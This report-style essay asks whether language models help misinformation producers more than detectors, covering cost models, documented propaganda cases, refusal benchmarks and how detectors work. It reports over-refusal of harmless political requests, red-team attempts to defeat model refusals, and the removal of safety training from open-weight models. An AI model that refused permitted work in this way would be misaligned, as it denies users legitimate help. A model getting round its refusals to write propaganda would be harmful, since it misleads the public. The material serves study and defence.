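# Do language models help misinformation producers more than misinformation detectors?

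## Producers, detectors and what counts as help

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of those who spread it. Language models are AI systems that produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They can write a false news story in seconds, rewrite it for another audience and generate a hundred approving comments. They can also flag suspicious posts, compare a claim with published evidence and draft a correction. People disagree about whether producers or detectors of misinformation gain more, partly because they measure different things.

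### Terms

Sources differ in how broadly they define "misinformation". *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, defines it regardless of intent. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026), a study of 409 laws and policies, limits it to falsehoods that people share without malice. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) limits it to false information from people who do not know it is false.

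The broad sense is more practical for comparing tools, because intent seldom shows in a text. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, who studied the work of the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, concede that fact-checkers often do not know at the outset whether a claim is false, let alone whether its author knew. A rumour can also change category as it spreads. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) points out that some people who pass on an honest mistake probably realise it is wrong. In the broad sense, disinformation is the part of misinformation that people spread knowing it is false or meaning to deceive.

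An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), an early study of how language models might change such operations, deliberately leaves the truth of the message out of its definition. A ministry that invents a thousand citizens to repeat an accurate statistic is therefore running an influence operation, even though a fact-checker would find nothing to correct in the posts.

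### The work on each side

A producer has to plan a campaign, write the material, adapt it to different audiences, publish it and amplify it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a case that includes all these steps. A French advertising agency, apparently working for paying clients, set up about 70 fake news sites. It used Claude to write articles and to give real journalism a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different readers. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X amplified them. Claude did most of the writing and adapting, but the agency still needed web domains, hosting and accounts that seemed to belong to real people.

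Defenders have to notice a false claim, judge it, remove or correct it, and get the correction to the people who saw the claim. A social media platform usually sees a campaign once its posts are circulating, whereas the developer of a model may see it earlier, during planning and drafting. Goldstein and colleagues say that a producer who relies on a model needs a capable model, access to it, a means of distribution and an audience that will believe the result. Defenders can intervene at any of these points.

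Full Fact's staff use software to help them monitor news media, politics and social media, then choose what to check based partly on how widely a claim has spread and whether it could hurt someone. Confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of the charity's published checks between January 2025 and March 2026, up from 8% in the same period a year earlier. The rise is real, but it is easy to read too much into it because fact-checkers do not sample claims at random. Also, of the 112 items that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues analysed, only two featured text from a chatbot, and nearly all the rest were video, audio or images.

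### Who wrote it, and whether it is true

Whether a model wrote a text and whether the text is true are separate questions, and every combination of answers occurs.

Machine-written text can be true. *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes RuntimeWire, an American outlet whose founder fed the transcript of a real conference into its AI system. The outlet published a story about six minutes later, ahead of *WIRED* and major newspapers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* covers a company that lets one-person newsrooms automate their writing and publishing in a similar way.

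Machine-written text can also be false. A man in rural Bangladesh wrote a program named "fake_news_3.py", which used Claude to produce at least 300 invented Bengali news stories, in batches, on behalf of an opposition party. "No one knows the news is fake", he wrote, according to Anthropic. News organisations can also publish such falsehoods without meaning to, and Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of their AI mishaps in *AI in journalism*.

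People wrote lies for centuries before language models existed. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the false claim that the United States government had created HIV in a laboratory. Goldstein and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which 27% of African American respondents still believed it.

Even the ordinary case, true text written by people, can serve a deception. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community. OpenAI's investigators sampled 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, including genuine scholarship under the wrong author's name. The scholarship was meant to lend respectability to a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia.

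Many experiments ask people only whether an item is "real" or "fake", which blurs whether a machine wrote it with whether it is false. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) gave 1,054 participants separate sliders, one for human or machine and another for legitimate or fake. Across 2,318 judgments, participants rated machine-written and human-written news almost identically on the human-or-machine slider. Only about 2% of the fragments were written by humans, so the comparison is weaker than the number of judgments suggests. Still, the average scores for all six models, which all date from before 2025, were close to the midpoint.

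### Three kinds of tool

The same confusion has affected software. An AI-text detector judges whether a model wrote a text, not whether the text is true, so a flawless one would flag RuntimeWire's story and pass the Soviet one. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand and Duenyas, 2025) treats this kind of detection as a question of where a text came from. For a while, some researchers used such detectors to find machine-written fake news directly. According to *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025), this made some sense while malicious users produced most machine-written news, but it became inadequate once newsrooms adopted the same models.

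A misinformation classifier addresses truth indirectly, by judging from wording alone whether content is false, much as an experienced editor might distrust a story for its tone. Automated fact-checking comes closest to what a human fact-checker does. It retrieves evidence and compares the claim with it, so it depends on the evidence existing. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) found that GPT-4, by now an old model, could not assess a significant share of claims even with web search results. Reports of brand-new events were especially hard to assess, since there was little yet to check them against.

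### Scoring a detector

The usual measures apply to all three tools, but an AI-text detector is meant to identify machine-written text, while the other two are meant to identify false content. Readers therefore can't use a score of 93% on one task to judge performance on the other.

The true positive rate is the share of target items that the tool flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are targets. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and the true positive rate (R), 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low.

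Most detectors give each item a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more targets but also flags more harmless items. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of targets caught against the share of harmless items flagged. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random target above a random harmless item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two detectors with the same AUROC can still perform very differently at the threshold a platform uses.

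Suppose that 10,000 of 1,000,000 posts are false, and that a detector has a true positive rate of 93% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 9,300 of the false posts and 9,900 of the 990,000 harmless ones. About 48% of its 19,200 flags are correct, even though the detector is working as specified. Harmless posts outnumber false ones by 99 to 1, so even a 1% error rate produces more wrong flags than correct ones.

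If p is the share of posts that are false, the general formula is:

precision = (p × true positive rate) / (p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

The same detector gives very different results as p changes:

| False posts | All posts | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 9,300 | 100 | 98.9% | 95.9% |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,300 | 9,900 | 48.4% | 63.7% |
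| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 930 | 9,990 | 8.5% | 15.6% |

The top row resembles many laboratory tests, in which half the items are false. A developer could truthfully report an F1 score of 96% from such a test, yet half the tool's flags would be wrong on a platform that installed it. AUROC would not reveal the problem either, because unlike precision it does not depend on how common the targets are. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits this contrast to work by Saito and Rehmsmeier in 2015. Plain accuracy is even more misleading, because in the million-post example the detector classifies 98.9% of posts correctly, while a tool that never flagged anything would score 99%.

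*HALLMARK* (2026) found this problem in real tools that look for faulty citations in scholarly papers. If 2% of citations are faulty, only 4% of the flags from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 are correct. By the formula above, the model must have been only about twice as likely to flag a faulty citation as a sound one. Even the best tool in the comparison raises four or five false alarms for each faulty citation it catches when 1–2% of citations are faulty.

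How much this matters depends on what happens to flagged posts. A precision of 48% is respectable for a list that people will review, although reviewing all 19,200 flagged posts at five minutes each would take 1,600 hours. That precision would be hard to defend for automatic deletion. To reach 90% precision in the same example, the detector would have to cut its false positive rate from 1% to about 0.1% without missing any more false posts.

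### Uplift

Uplift is what a user achieves with a model beyond what the same user would achieve without it. Anthropic applies the term to misuse, asking how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks for differences in speed, scale and depth. The term can also be applied to defenders, such as a fact-checker, whose baseline is what she can do with a search engine and a telephone. Software that doubles the number of suspicious claims she notices gives her little uplift if she can still check only five a day.

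A model's raw ability is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps either producers or detectors. A model that can write a convincing false article is less help to a state broadcaster, which already employs writers, than to one man with a laptop. In Anthropic's cases, the campaigns with the largest genuine audiences ran through state media and got their reach from radio and television channels.

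Studies of the question measure help in at least four ways: how much a producer puts out, how accurately a tool detects it, how far it changes readers' minds, and how many real people it reaches. These measures can give opposite results. The French agency's 8,913 articles are a large increase in output. Yet most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little observable engagement, and the company placed the network in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which grades how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

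Wide reach does not establish that misinformation is persuasive or harmful either. Goldstein and colleagues call clicks and shares inadequate proxies for influence. They cite a study of American Twitter users in late 2017, which found that interacting with accounts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, a state-linked troll operation, had no substantial effect on users' political attitudes. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that most items in their collection with at least a million views had little or no potential to cause specific harm, often because the subject was trivial or because believers had no reason to act on it.

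Misinformation can also do harm when it reaches only a tiny audience. In 2000, very few South Africans had heard of a molecular biologist's false theory, published in an academic journal, that HIV does not cause AIDS. But President Thabo Mbeki had, and he changed the country's health policy because of it, with disastrous results.

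## Producing false content with a language model

Spreading a false story takes more writing than the story itself. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four stages: a news article that makes the claim, biographies for the fake accounts that will share it, posts in which those accounts react, and replies agreeing with the posts. Wei and colleagues list other tasks producers give models, such as translating a claim and fitting it to the politics or fears of a particular group. A producer can also have a model slant a true story, as the French advertising agency in Anthropic's report did.

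### What was expensive before

Repeating a message took little effort long before language models. In a "copypasta" campaign, many accounts post the same message word for word. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes this as a way to exploit people's tendency to believe what they have heard often. Other producers used simple software that swapped a few words in each copy. Either way, a reader who saw several of the posts could easily tell that they had a common source.

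Original articles cost more to produce with human writers than with language models. At the height of Russia's campaign around the 2016 American election, 400 people at the Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 items a week. Williams and colleagues cite a Chinese content service that charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words. At that rate, ten articles a day, or 300 a month, would cost about $4,500. They estimate that the same 300 articles would cost 30 cents with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, or $9 with Meta's Llama 3 on a rented machine. The comparison somewhat understates the cost of using the models because it leaves out paying someone to read the articles before they go online.

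Good writing in a foreign language used to be hard to get, however much an operation paid. Musser (2023) notes in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* that stilted phrasing and idioms translated word for word have often exposed foreign operators. Some may have settled for volume because they could not write believable characters. Language models have largely removed this problem, but they were still weak on local detail when Williams and colleagues tested 13 models from 2019 to 2024. British participants thought a human had written 53% of machine-written items that attacked a member of parliament from the left, but only 44% of those about a changed voting date in London.

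People who ran invented personas once had to remember who each character was and how it talked. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that small models running on a producer's own hardware can keep a character's manner consistent across contexts, although this consistency may also help defenders recognise the character.

### The cost of a usable post

Musser compares two ways of getting a short post that is good enough to publish. In one, a person writes it. In the other, a model drafts posts and a person checks them, discarding the bad ones. The costs are:

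cost by hand = w / L

cost with a model = (w / (α × L) + c) / p

The hourly wage is w, and L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour. A person can prompt for and check drafts α times as fast as they can write posts. Running the model costs c per draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit. Dividing by p accounts for the drafts that the producer pays for but discards.

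The model is cheaper whenever p is greater than 1/α + (c × L) / w. The second term is usually small, so p must exceed roughly 1/α. For example, a person who checks drafts six times as fast as they write can discard about four in five and still save money by using the model.

Musser took the wages ($1.41 to $9.53 an hour) and writing speeds (5 to 25 posts an hour) from job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll operations. The range for α, the ratio of checking speed to writing speed, is 2 to 10 and comes from studies of programmers who used AI to complete code. At the midpoints, a worker earns $5.47 an hour, writes 15 posts an hour and checks drafts six times as fast. A human-written post then costs 36.5 cents, while a model's draft costs about 1 cent to generate and 6.1 cents to check. If three drafts in four are usable, a usable post costs 7.1 / 0.75, or 9.4 cents, which is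 74% less than a human-written one.

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change to the example | By hand | With a model | Usable drafts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5¢ | 9.4¢ | 19% |
| Checking is 2 times as fast as writing | 36.5¢ | 25.6¢ | 53% |
| Checking is 10 times as fast as writing | 36.5¢ | 6.2¢ | 13% |
| Wage of $1.41 | 9.4¢ | 3.4¢ | 27% |
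| Wage of $9.53 | 63.5¢ | 15.5¢ | 18% |
| 5 handwritten posts an hour | 109.4¢ | 25.6¢ | 18% |
| 25 handwritten posts an hour | 21.9¢ | 6.2¢ | 21% |
| Model costs 0.06¢ per draft | 36.5¢ | 8.2¢ | 17% |
| Model costs 2.4¢ per draft | 36.5¢ | 11.3¢ | 23% |

How quickly people can check a model's drafts has the most effect on whether the model pays for itself, while wages and writing speed have more effect on how much money it saves. Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of these numbers. On average, the model broke even when 25% of its drafts were usable, and 95% of the results fell between 12% and 51%. In a campaign of ten million posts, a model with 75% usable drafts saved $3 million on average, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

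Running a model was a minor expense in 2023 and still is. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists a leading Chinese model at $10 per million tokens of output, where a token is a word or part of one. A 40-token post would therefore cost 0.04 cents, plus the cost of the instructions and any reasoning the model writes first. Dropping the human check would remove almost all the remaining cost. In 2023, Musser thought this unlikely for most campaigns, except those meant only to drown out discussion of a subject. It is easier to imagine now. TechLetters' *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation* describes a simulation in which 1,000 AI operators worked on a population of 10,000 simulated users. The simulation is some evidence of what software can do unattended, but very little evidence of how real people would react.

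Musser's calculation covers only drafting, and maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more. If everything else in a campaign cost ten times as much as the writing, a 74% saving on writing would cut the total bill by only about 7%. The calculation also excludes any benefit from better writing, which mattered in the best-documented case of a real producer that switched to a model.

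### A propaganda site before and after

DC Weekly looked like a Washington news site, but it belonged to a Russian influence operation and its journalists were fictional. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues downloaded nearly everything the site had published before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. They dated its adoption of AI to 20 September 2023. Until then, the site copied articles word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and replaced the source's name with its own. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories elsewhere. One article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

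The researchers compared 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times what it had been in the site's busier earlier months. They excluded the two months just before the switch from the baseline because output had dropped sharply then, and including them would have exaggerated the increase.

By Musser's formula, DC Weekly had little to gain from a language model, because it was already getting its articles almost free by copying them. The main benefit was probably a wider choice of material. Before the switch, the site needed sources that already shared its slant. Afterwards it could take a story from Fox News, or translate one from Russian state media, and have the model rewrite it in the tone it wanted. One article contained a note from the model describing a context that "favors Republicans and Trump while portraying Democrats and Biden in a negative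 light". The operators also had the model score stories for importance, which presumably helped them choose what to run.

The articles' subjects also changed. A separate language model scored how strongly each article related to four topics, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between June and October, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns, from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime and from 0.70 to 0.83 for international news. It fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for American domestic news. The increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers accounted for coverage of Ukraine and of the war that began in Israel that October.

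Their evidence that the site covered a greater variety of topics is less convincing. They estimated the mix of 28 topics in each article and calculated its entropy, which is zero when an article has a single topic and rises as the topics become more evenly mixed. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this measures the variety within a typical article, and a site could publish articles that each cover many topics but all cover the same ones. The wider range of sources is better evidence of breadth.

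To test whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers also found the site equally credible in both periods. The survey could have missed a modest difference, since it used only ten articles from each period, all on one topic. Still, the articles produced with GPT-3 did roughly as well as the older ones, which were written by experienced partisan writers.

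Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else in the operation, such as its staff or budget, may have changed at the same time. Most of the articles also served only to make the site look real enough to pass off more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, as news. The best known, a false claim that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress.

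### Which models refuse

GPT-3 did not stop DC Weekly's operators, and for a long time few models would have. Williams and colleagues sent 2,200 requests for British election disinformation to 13 models, without trying to get around refusals. Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of the requests in either of the study's two scenarios. These models refused more often when the request specified a right-wing author than a left-wing one. Models that refused the malicious requests also tended to refuse some innocent questions about elections.

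More recent models differ greatly in how often they produce content they should withhold. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), published by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, reports tests of eight models, with contributions from the AI security company Enkrypt AI. The testers acted as attackers and tried to defeat the models' refusals. The table gives the share of attempts that produced content the model should have withheld. "Other harmful content" covers matters such as weapons, drugs and planning crimes.

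| Model | Misinformation | Other harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.75% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 0.25% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 34.25% | 3.75% |
| Mistral Medium | 47.25% | 11.78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.75% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.25% | 30.5% |
| Huihui AI (safety training removed) | 80% | 74.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 resisted almost every request for other harmful content but produced misinformation most of the time. Their safety training evidently worked on the other harmful content but did not extend to false news. The last two rows fit this pattern, since the model without safety training scored only about six percentage points higher than DeepSeek-R1 on misinformation but 44 points higher on other harmful content. War and conflict had the highest rates of any subject, from 8% for Claude to 95% for the Huihui model.

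*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test of 17 models, run in July 2026. The researchers collected claims published by Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets, kept those that would do serious harm if people wrongly believed them, and asked each model to write social media posts promoting them. The requests didn't mention disinformation or where the claims came from. A model counted as complying if its post repeated the claim at full strength or made it worse. Another model judged compliance, and agreed with human judges 92.3% of the time. The researchers also asked for posts about 50 harmless political facts, such as Finland and Sweden joining NATO.

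| Model | Complied with state claims | Made the claim worse | Complied with harmless claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 1.1% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 0.0% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% | 0.5% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 0.7% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 0.0% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.1% | 0.2% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.6% | 0.1% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.7% | 17.3% | 96% |
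| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8% | 1.5% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 65.7% | 2.1% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.5% | 15.8% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.6% | 4.2% | 96% |
| GLM 5.2 | 75.6% | 6.1% | 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.3% | 9.5% | 97% |
| Ministral 3B | 87.9% | 66.5% | 95% |
| Ministral 8B | 88.6% | 63.5% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7% | 62.2% | 96% |

Compliance depended on a model's developer much more than on its size. The Claude models were the most resistant, partly because they tend to resist writing political posts in general, and they fell short on roughly three in ten of the harmless requests. Newer models are not always more cautious, as Claude Opus 5 complied with 13.2% of the state claims, compared with about 3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but it softened the claim in 35% of cases and never made it worse. The small Ministral models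 usually added invented details.

Some refusals reflected censorship and had little to do with preventing harm. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests but only 18% of requests about well-documented facts that embarrass China, such as the suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests. Kimi K3 complied with 88% and 24%, respectively, and its developer, Moonshot, blocked some of the requests outright. Quelle and colleagues think such censorship also lowers the Chinese models' compliance with state claims.

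The test is an imperfect measure of how readily models produce misinformation. The researchers excluded claims that an automated check had found true, but the remaining claims could include some that were unverifiable or slanted rather than false, so the posts models wrote when they complied were not always false. All the requests were in English, and models may well comply more often in languages where they have had less safety training.

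In Musser's formula, refusals reduce p, the share of usable drafts. The compliance rate only approximates p, because a compliant post can be useless and a softened one can still serve a campaign. As a rough guide, Claude Haiku 4.5's 9% compliance rate is below every break-even point in the cost table, so a producer with claims like these would do better to write by hand. The models from OpenAI, Google and Meta all complied at least 44.5% of the time, well above the 19% needed to break even in the main example, so using them would still save money there. Refusals are least effective against the kind of work DC Weekly wanted, because a request to rewrite a news article in a cynical tone looks ordinary and often is. The deception is visible only to someone who can see the fake journalists and the hundreds of similar requests.

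### Models that anyone can download

If a model refuses a producer's requests, the producer can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

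Even a much longer lag would make little difference to drafting propaganda, since DC Weekly's operators managed with GPT-3 in 2023. An open-weight model also doesn't have to be as good as a closed one. If 75% of the closed model's drafts in the cost example are usable, and the open-weight model produces only 90% as many usable drafts, switching raises the cost of a usable post from 9.4 to 10.5 cents. Musser estimates that when such an alternative exists, even ideal monitoring of a closed model would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign.

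Many open-weight models refuse some requests when first released. Kimi K3 was among the more resistant models in the July test, although GLM 5.2 and Gemma 4 31B, also open-weight, complied more than three-quarters of the time. But people can remove the safety training and share the modified model. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such original models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that people had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged the available methods of preventing such misuse to be immature.

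Size is more of an obstacle, at least for the best models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Stored at half a byte each, they would take up 1.5 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the risk from the largest open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But writing posts doesn't require the largest models. Williams and colleagues found that several small models, which run on an ordinary personal computer, were about as good as much larger ones at passing for human.

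Producers who use downloadable models can still have trouble evading detection. The developers of the open model Apertus tried to use it to write biographies, posts and short articles for an influence operation in several less widely spoken languages. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that they could not produce text that got past common free AI-text detectors. Detectability protects readers only where someone runs a detector.

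Musser suspects that producers often settle for whatever tool is easy to use instead of seeking out the cheapest or safest one, and points to networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's refusal messages in 2023, apparently without anyone reading them first. A refusal may be enough to make such producers give up. The campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI have exposed used Claude and ChatGPT even though downloadable models were available, but those are the campaigns that the two companies could see. Developers of open-weight models have no comparable record of what people do with them.

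## How AI-text detectors work and what limits them

Unlike a model's developer, a platform or fact-checker usually has only the finished text to examine. Most detection methods rely on unintended differences between how models and people write, but watermarking relies on a hidden pattern that the developer adds to the model's text.

### Trained classifiers

To build a classifier, developers collect texts by people, have language models write comparable ones, and label both sets. The software then learns which features distinguish them. In the simplest classifiers, the features are counts of words and short phrases. For more elaborate ones, developers retrain a small language model. In 2019, for example, OpenAI adapted a model called RoBERTa to recognise text from its own GPT-2. The classifier then gives each new text a score.

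Classifiers usually fail on text unlike their training examples. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) points out that a classifier needs retraining for each new language model. Subject matter also makes a difference. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten detectors. One, Imitate Before Detection, came second on the kinds of text it had trained on, but its AUROC was only 0.77 on RAID, an outside collection of texts. A RoBERTa classifier scored 0.555 there, barely better than guessing.

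### Likelihood tests

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A likelihood test runs a model over the suspicious text and adds up the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the tokens that actually appear. This total, the log-likelihood, is higher for predictable text. Models use likely words more often than people do, so a high total suggests that a model wrote the text. But the total also depends on the subject, because an article about an obscure mineral is improbable whoever wrote it. Better tests therefore compare the total with a baseline.

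DetectGPT, from 2023, gets its baseline from altered copies. Another model replaces a few phrases in the text, many times over, and the detector computes:

DetectGPT score = log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

Here p is the probability under the scoring model, x is the original text and x′ stands for the altered copies. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that machine-written text tends to lie near a local peak of probability, so most changes make it less likely. Changes to human writing have a less consistent effect, so a high score suggests that a machine wrote the text.

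Scoring so many copies is slow. Fast-DetectGPT replaces them with a direct calculation, which Zhou and colleagues set out in full:

Fast-DetectGPT score = (L − E) / s

The score is (L − E) / s, where L is the log-likelihood of the text, E is the average log-likelihood the text would have if a model had picked the token at each position, given the same preceding words, and s is the standard deviation of that log-likelihood. For example, if a 100-token text has a log-likelihood of −230, and the model's picks would average −260 with a standard deviation of 15, the score is 30 / 15, or 2. Human writing tends to score lower than model-written text.

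Binoculars, from 2024, uses two closely related models. It measures how improbable the actual tokens are under one model, and how improbable the second model's predictions are under the first:

Binoculars score = average of −log p(actual tokens) / average of −log p(tokens the second model predicts)

A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text. The division corrects for unusual requests. If someone asks a model for a recipe in the style of a legal contract, it will write improbable sentences, and a detector that hasn't seen the request could mistake them for human writing. But the second model's predictions for such a text are also scattered and improbable, so the ratio stays low.

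All these tests work best when the scoring model is the one that wrote the text, but the person running the test seldom knows which model that was. They also work less well when the writer sets the model to choose words more randomly. Formulaic human writing, such as a standard legal notice, can look machine-written because it is so predictable.

### Rewriting tests

In a rewriting test, the detector asks a language model to polish the suspicious text and measures how much the model changes, for instance by counting the words inserted, deleted or replaced. Models tend to make few changes to machine-written text because it already resembles what they would write. If the rewrite changes 10 words in 100, the text is more likely to be machine-written than if it changes 40. The detector can apply a threshold to the amount of change or feed it into a classifier.

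Carefully edited human writing causes false alarms because the rewriting model changes little of it. The number of changes also depends on the model and the instruction it is given, so a threshold that works for one model may not work for another. In a 20-word post, a difference of two or three changes can reverse the classification.

### Asking a model for a verdict

The easiest method is to paste the text into a chatbot and ask who wrote it. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, using 15 models, 1,000 human-written texts and 15,000 machine-written ones. The models were told to label each text "human" or "machine" and explain their choice, and they gave more than 233,000 usable answers.

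The models from 2023 and early 2024 classified nearly every text as human-written. The next generation often misclassified human writing as AI-generated, while most of the 2026 models made few errors of either kind. The human texts came from a public collection, so the newest models may have been trained on some of them. Models were not consistently better or worse at recognising their own text than other models' text.

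The models' explanations are less useful than they look, partly because models cited coherence as evidence of both human and machine writing. They often cited generic, tidy structure as evidence of machine writing, and specific detail sometimes led them to mistake machine text for human writing. A one-word verdict also gives the user no threshold to adjust, so a platform that wants fewer false alarms can only reword the instruction and test it again.

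### Detectors with a guaranteed error rate

Most detectors output a score and leave the user to decide how high is too high. Zhou and colleagues built one that limits the false positive rate in advance. Its score is a version of Fast-DetectGPT's in which a trained model replaces the raw log-probabilities. To interpret the score, the detector compares it with those of m human texts, all from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022:

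p-value = (1 + number of human texts that score higher) / (1 + m)

If nine out of 999 human comparison texts score higher than a new text, the new text has a p-value of 10 / 1,000, or 1%. A user who flags only texts with p-values of 1% or less should wrongly flag about 1% of human texts in the long run.

The guarantee depends on the new text being similar to the human texts in the comparison. Scores vary a lot between kinds of writing, so the user chooses one of eight categories, such as news or medicine. If the user doesn't choose, the detector reports the highest of the eight p-values, which is the most cautious option. In tests with the false positive rate limited to 1%, the actual rate ranged from 0% to 2.7% and was highest for news. That could be chance, since the reported rates imply only about 150 human texts per category.

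A detector that raises few false alarms can still miss many machine-written texts. On the RAID texts, the detector's false positive rate was 0.7% at the 1% setting, but it caught only 45% of the texts by GPT-4, an old model. At the 5% setting it caught 78%. The chance that a text is machine-written also depends on how common such texts are, so a p-value of 1% does not mean that the chance is 99%. If 10,000 of a million posts came from models and the detector performed as it did on RAID at the 1% setting, it would flag 4,500 of them along with 6,930 human posts, so only 39% of the flagged posts would be machine-written.

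### Watermarks

A watermark makes this kind of calculation much more reliable, because the developer knows exactly what pattern to look for. In the design that Sadasivan and colleagues describe, a secret key and the preceding token determine a random split of the vocabulary before each new token. Tokens on one side, the "green list", become more likely. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count how many tokens are on them. The test is:

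z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the favoured list for each token, and g is the number of tokens in the text that were on their list. Someone writing without the key would choose about γT favoured tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). So z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds the count expected by chance.

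With half the vocabulary on the list and 70% of the text's tokens hitting it, the result depends heavily on length:

| Tokens | On the favoured list | z | Chance of scoring this high by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 17.5 (on average) | 2.0 | 1 in 44 |
| 40 | 28 | 2.5 | 1 in 175 |
| 100 | 70 | 4.0 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 200 | 140 | 5.7 | 1 in 130 million |

At 200 tokens, chance is not a plausible explanation for the score. But many social media posts are only about 25 tokens long, and a platform that flagged posts of that length with a z-score of 2 or more would wrongly flag about 23,000 of every million unwatermarked ones.

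The watermark can also be hard to detect in long texts if the model has little choice of words. If only 55% of tokens are on the list, 200 tokens give a z of just 1.4, and reaching 4 takes 1,600 tokens. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, a title whose second word has no acceptable substitute. Light proofreading also leaves a faint mark, because the person chose nearly all the words. But a translation by Claude carries the watermark, since Claude chose every word.

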